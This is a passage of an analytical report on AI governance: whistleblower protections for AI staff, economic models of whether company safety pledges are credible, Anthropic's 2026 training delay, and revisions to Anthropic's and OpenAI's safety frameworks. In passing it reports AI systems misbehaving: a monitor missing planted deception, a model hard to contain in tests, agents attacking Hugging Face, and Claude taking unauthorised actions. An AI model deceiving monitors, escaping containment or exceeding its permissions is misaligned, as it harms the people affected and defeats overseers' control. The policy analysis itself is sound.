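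In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

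OpenAI met the first demand. The effect was visible in the October 2026 letter, in which three people it had just fired were able to criticise it publicly within about a week. California now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal process, which meets part of the second demand. But no US law gives staff a protected route to an independent evaluator, and companies have generally not accepted the fourth demand.

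The 2026 dispute also resembles one from before the letter. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. More than two years later, the company's rules on sharing work with outsiders were apparently still not clear enough to prevent a similar dispute.

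### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Most US employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do little for an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The table compares it with the EU's Whistleblower Directive and with a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

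| | Whom it covers | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority to act |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company and the authorities; the public in limited cases |
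| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, and people in the company with authority to act |

Suppose an alignment researcher in San Francisco finds that the monitor on an internal model misses 40% of planted deception, and the company keeps using the model. This may be legal. If the researcher reasonably believes that using the model creates a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, they can tell the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. The act does not protect them if they think the model will merely lie to programmers. A colleague in pre-training who noticed the same flaw might not be covered, because assessing catastrophic risks isn't part of their job.

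If the company then fired the researcher, the researcher would have to show that the report had contributed to the decision. The company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Citing "breach of trust" without supporting facts would not be enough. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

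SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR or journalists, so the act would probably not have protected Korbak for what he told METR. He defends the disclosure as part of his job rather than as whistleblowing.

The EU's directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It doesn't cover dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious risk that a company ignores may well be a breach. Protection is weakest for models still in testing, because of the act's research exemption. Staff can go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But the directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it would do little to protect the researcher in San Francisco.

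The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering dangers that don't break any law. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. But signing is voluntary.

The federal bill would protect staff who report a danger even if it breaks no law, whether or not they have safety jobs. It does not list outside evaluators as recipients of these reports either. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

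### Resignations, testimony and anonymous sources

The value of a public warning as evidence depends mostly on whether the person was in a position to know and whether anyone else can check the claim. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Anyone with access to security records from the time could check whether this was true. Senators could also ask follow-up questions, and lying to Congress is a crime.

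The most widely read warning of 2026 was harder to check. In September a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years of pre-training work there and at OpenAI. The resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This is good evidence that some of Anthropic's staff believe AI could kill everyone. Pre-training researchers can closely observe how fast models improve, but their work gives them no special knowledge of how likely human extinction is.

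People who resign publicly are not a representative sample, and they leave for different reasons, so a combined count of "safety departures" would not mean much. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, with varying explanations. KFGO reports that one OpenAI researcher quit over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a colleague, an accusation the executive called "absolutely false".

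If the most worried employees leave, those who remain will on average be less worried, even if the models have become more dangerous. Warnings also tend to come late. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle in which executives lose interest in a safety team and underfund it, and its members speak out only afterward.

Private motives can distort testimony in either direction. A dismissed employee wants to restore their reputation, and someone starting a new organisation may want attention and donors. Staff who own shares have a reason to keep quiet, so a warning that could cost them money is more likely to be sincere. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show he was right about the risks. Motives matter much less when somebody can check the claim against a document.

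Anonymous reports are harder to weigh, because readers often can't tell how many people spoke or what jobs they had. Suppose a news site reports that many employees of an AI company think its strongest internal model is unsafe to release, and that the model has been hard to contain in tests. The company replies only that it takes safety seriously, which neither confirms nor denies what the employees said.

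The claim about containment would be more useful, because the tests must have left records that METR or another evaluator could ask to see. "Many employees" is much vaguer. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March, so even if only 1% held this view, a reporter could find 45 people to say so. A petition gives a firmer number. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees, nearly 9% of the March workforce, signed one called Pacing the Frontier. At least that share agreed with it, and others may have agreed but been afraid to sign.

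An evaluator could get a better estimate by sending every member of the safety staff the same anonymous questions, including whether they know of a test result the company left out. It should also send them to people who left in the past year.

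## Which safety commitments are believable, and how well companies have kept them

Employees sometimes reveal that a company has broken a safety promise, but customers, investors and governments have to decide much earlier whether to believe the promise, usually with little inside information. Two simple models from economics can help them, one about what a commitment reveals about the company making it and the other about whether the company has a good reason to keep it.

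### Signals that a careless company would not copy

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used signalling to explain why employers might value a degree even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. If able students find a degree easier to earn, having one is a sign of ability. Similar reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose that some are careful and others careless, and outsiders can't tell which is which. Being believed to be careful is worth B to a company, because it brings customers, recruits and gentler regulation. A commitment separates the two kinds of company only if

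cost to a careful company ≤ B < cost to a careless company.

The numbers in this example are all invented. B is 100, and a policy document costs either kind of company 1 to write. If readers took the document as proof of care, both kinds would gain 99 by publishing one, so both would publish and readers would have no reason to believe either.

Open inspection works better. It costs a careful company 40 in staff time and lost secrets, but it costs a careless company 160, because inspectors find faults it has to fix or explain to its customers. Either company would gain 100 before these costs, so the careful one comes out 60 ahead and lets the inspectors in, while the careless one would lose 60 and refuses.

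This result is fragile. If the careless company can choose what the inspectors see, its cost of inspection may fall from 160 to 70, and it will then welcome inspectors too. If being believed becomes worth 200, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares to the public, even a careless company will accept inspection at a cost of 160. In either case, outsiders can no longer learn anything from a company's willingness to be inspected.

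The model assumes that a company knows whether it is careful or careless, that outsiders roughly know the costs, and that being believed is worth the same to every company. Real companies are often careful about some risks and careless about others. A small, careful company might also find inspection too expensive, and outsiders relying on the model would wrongly class it as careless.

### When breaking a promise pays

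Even a careful company can be tempted to break a promise that has become expensive. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime deals with this kind of temptation. A promise holds when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking it.

Suppose a company would gain 50 by breaking a promise and would be penalized 100 if caught. If outsiders would detect a breach 20% of the time, the expected penalty is only 20, so the company breaks its promise. To deter it, either the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% or, with detection still at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 250.

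Repeated checks make detection more likely. Four yearly checks, each with an independent 20% chance of detecting a continuing breach, would together detect it about 59% of the time. That would be enough in this example if the penalty still mattered to the company by the fourth year.

The model treats a company as one decision-maker who knows the odds and cares only about the expected result. This is too cynical, since many people keep promises because they think they should. It is also too optimistic, since an executive may collect the gain this year and leave before anyone imposes the penalty.

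Legal penalties in the United States are currently small compared with the possible gains. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The main deterrent therefore has to be the fear of losing customers, staff or political goodwill, which works only if people find out about broken commitments.

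### Five kinds of commitment

The table applies both models to the commitments that AI companies make most often.

| Commitment | Could a careless company copy it cheaply? | How would outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, especially if the wording is vague | They can compare versions, but need internal records to see whether staff followed it |
| Named safety team | Yes, for a year or two | They usually learn when it closes, but not when managers ignore it |
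| Compute pledge | Yes, if nobody checks; keeping it is expensive | They need reliable records of how the company used its chips |
| Inspection rights | No, if inspectors choose where to look | Inspectors can report a refusal, if their contract allows it |
| Delay | Only if the company was going to wait anyway | They can see release dates but not training schedules |

A safety framework limits what a company can do if it names a test result that would stop a release, but not if it only promises to "take risks into account." California's law also makes large developers follow the framework they publish, so a specific promise now carries some legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe the promise, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

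A safety team adds more to a company's credibility than its cost suggests, because its members know what the company promised them and can resign and say publicly if it breaks those promises. If Jan Leike and his former colleagues had not spoken out, outsiders would probably never have learned that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team far less than the promised 20% of its compute.

Audited figures from OpenAI on its compute use would have made anonymous sources unnecessary. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify it. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on the classifiers that block misuse, and 4% on all other research, while 7% is idle. If the company had promised 20% to alignment,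 such figures would show that it was far behind. It might be tempted to relabel other projects as alignment, though. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably serves both safety and sales, so the auditor would need a rule for dividing its compute between the two.

Inspection is the most convincing commitment in the table, but its terms matter a great deal. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and OpenAI made a similar pledge. A careless company would have much less to fear from a six-week review of documents it had chosen itself than from permanent access.

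### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. He said the company did this "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not because of an incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic could delay the run again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), which leaves the company as the only judge of whether it has made enough progress.

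Over the previous months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the same time, it paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

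#### Was it costly?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Even if the delay cost Anthropic only 5% of one quarter's revenue, it would lose about $840 million at the third-quarter rate.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward a company for announcing a delay, a careless company will want to announce one too. But a single morning's trading is weak evidence that investors do this, since the shares had been listed for only 11 days and Amodei's essay contained a lot of other news.

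The staff transfers are a stronger signal than the delay. A careless company would be reluctant to take more than 100 people off improving its models, and those people would know if their work hadn't actually changed. But Anthropic could move them back without announcing it.

#### Was it real?

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and had planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

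Young's reply works against the suspicion of a secret pretraining run, which would occupy many staff and chips and so would probably be detected. It doesn't work if Anthropic gave a flattering name to an ordinary gap in its schedule, because there might then be no hidden run to reveal. To rule that out, an outsider would need the training schedule from before the decision, records of how the company used its chips in the meantime, and the security and alignment goals it wanted to meet. METR's team in Anthropic's offices is in a better position than most to ask for these.

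Anthropic's share prospectus offers some support. In the version filed on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the filing did not include the model's name or the dates, so this may be the same delay or an earlier one. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so the penalty for inventing a delay there is much larger than for a misleading blog post. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This warning is weaker evidence that the company expected these effects, because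 prospectuses are full of warnings and a company can get into trouble for leaving one out.

#### How much did it slow anything down?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run will start in January with those improvements.

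This makes it harder to accept Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial, but the two claims are about different things. A product could reach customers six weeks late even if the underlying research lost only a few days. The estimate also leaves out security, which was much of the delay's purpose. If better security stops a thief from copying the weights, the six weeks were worthwhile regardless of their effect on the pace of research.

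The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that using it throughout rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5–5 months respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Because both estimates come from the same model, their agreement doesn't add much confidence.

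Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, so it can end the wait at any time. It also decides which of its models count as advancing the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes six more generations of Claude once AI starts rapidly improving itself, so the waits would total 84 days.

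#### What the delay suggests about Anthropic

Amodei has long defended a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that new recruits are asked to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices made them choose Anthropic. This signalling argument depends on recruits being able to tell a real practice from one that is only advertised.

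Critics suspect that calls for a slowdown are self-interested. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, because it stays in front. Delaying only its own work is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gives up part of its lead.

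In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own, except by letting in embedded evaluators. The November delay counts somewhat against that reading. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz still finds the company's record mixed, since it sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up in November, but it does not oblige the company to do the same for its next model.

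### The White House commitments of 2023

Some of the companies' safety commitments are now old enough for researchers to check. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems.

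Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company received 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents they found by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

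The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%, or four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about half of the available points.

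The 11 companies with zeros did not necessarily leave their weights unprotected. Some had hardly any models of their own to protect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may have withheld details of their protections for security reasons.

The same method can also be too generous. Because the researchers excluded press reports, Fortune's reporting that OpenAI had given its Superalignment team far too little compute could not lower the company's score. The 30 indicators also count equally, though seven concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights. A company that failed all three security indicators and met the rest would still score 90%.

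The study is therefore best read as a measure of how well companies document their promises. It is a weak measure of whether they kept them, partly because of how the commitments were worded. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance with either version.

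Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it, that fit what each company does, and that the public can verify. For example, companies could report after six months what they had done about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House Accord of 2026 improves on the earlier commitments by calling for outside auditors.

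### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. These commitments were much more specific than the White House commitments and had a deadline.

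METR keeps a list of companies that have published such frameworks, which in effect scores each company yes or no. By March 2025 the list included 12 of the 20 signatories. One of the 12 was xAI, which had published only a draft and said it would publish a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI missed that deadline, and xAI published the final version in August.

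*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed the quality of the 12 frameworks, which a list like METR's can't show. It scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting what their competitors were already doing.

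Both measures are based on documents, so a company could score well by writing an excellent framework and then ignore it. Even when the facts are public, it can be hard to agree on whether a company has kept its commitments, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google released the model to the public as experimental in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, because they thought the safety results should have been available as soon as the public could use the model. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, which did not say clearly whether an experimental release counted.

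### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to make their practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". In the deterrence model, the institute is trying to raise both the chance of detection and the penalty.

For the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Grades run from F (0) to A (4). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports these scores and warns that they do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

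Reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and the companies' own disclosures, which is a broader base than the White House study used. The institute also sent the companies a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine completed it. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not respond, and all three companies that received an F are among them. Those three may have practices as bad as the grade suggests, or the reviewers may have had too little information. A careful company would usually want to answer, so its failure to respond is a bad sign, but readers can't tell from it which practices are at fault.

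The index came out in early July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's four break-ins had gone unnoticed since January. Neither company had disclosed anything yet, so the reviewers ranked them first and second without knowing about these events. Both may still deserve to rank above the others, since the public knows even less about those companies' internal incidents. But an index based on public information misses failures that a company has not found or admitted.

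The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also doesn't seem to lower companies' grades much for weakening a promise. Anthropic scored 2.64 in 2025 and slightly higher a year later, even though it had given up the best-known promise in its safety framework in between. The comparison is rough because the indicators had changed too, and Anthropic may have improved in other areas.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

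That promise was to stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures could not keep up. It changed as follows across the main versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training if it could not meet its own safety requirements | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
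| October 2024 | Still to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | Also if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | To delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant | Whenever either condition was not met |

Anthropic widened the exception to its promise before dropping the promise. In 2023, only something like a national emergency would have released the company from it. A year later, a careless competitor was enough, although Anthropic said it would in that case openly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. By 2026, the company had separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it had put most of the stricter safeguards in the second group.

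Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could provide some of the security it had called for at the highest levels. It replaced the old promise with regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

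The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. Competition was already intense then, and the promise was partly meant to bind the company when keeping it became difficult. The problems with testing and security are better reasons, because the company learned much more about both after it wrote the first version.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on open reporting but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. If a company's rule is to stop at a fixed point, outsiders who know the test results can tell when the company breaks it. If the rule is to stop when executives think the risk is significant, outsiders can hardly ever prove a violation.

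Anthropic slowed its own training twice within a year of giving up the duty to pause, which complicates the critics' case. In August 2026 it paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and in November it delayed its next model. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts the August pause with the company's earlier statement that it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. The two slowdowns suggest that Anthropic's leaders meant some of what they wrote in 2023. They give less reassurance about how the company would act under different leaders or if it had fallen behind.

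Companies need to be able to correct their policies, because a rule written in 2023 may turn out to be useless or even harmful. But a promise that a company can rewrite at any time carries almost no penalty, because the company can change the rule just before it would have to break it. California's law now requires large developers to publish and explain any important change to their framework within 30 days. To be more believable, a company could also announce that any weakening would take effect only after six months, or only with the agreement of someone outside management.

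### OpenAI's bar for release

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required staff to score a model's risk in each category before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the second score. It can now sell a model rated High if it decides the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI said it wanted clearer and more practical criteria, and it dropped the lower risk levels because they had made no difference to what staff did. This explanation is reasonable, and the old scores also required a good deal of judgement. But it is easier for an outsider to ask whether a model is Medium than whether it is safe enough, because the first version described what Medium meant.

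OpenAI also added an exception that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, make sure that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

These conditions limit the exception, and outsiders could check whether a company makes the promised public announcement. But the exception becomes a problem when several companies have similar ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, both can relax their commitments, and each can then cite the other as justification.

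In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that staff had fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities. In 2025 it limited that promise to models whose weights it planned to release, and left the change out of its published list of revisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised both the change and having to compare the documents to find it. Most customers will never make that comparison, so an unannounced revision may harm a company even less than an announced one.

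OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026, despite the model's Critical rating for hacking, was the hardest test of the framework so far. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could have sold Astra only after safeguards had lowered that rating two levels, to Medium. OpenAI might have argued that they had, but the 2025 version required it only to conclude that the safeguards were strong enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra would have met the original standard.

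When OpenAI publishes its planned rewrite of the framework, readers could start by checking whether it specifies a test result that would prevent the release of a model like Astra.
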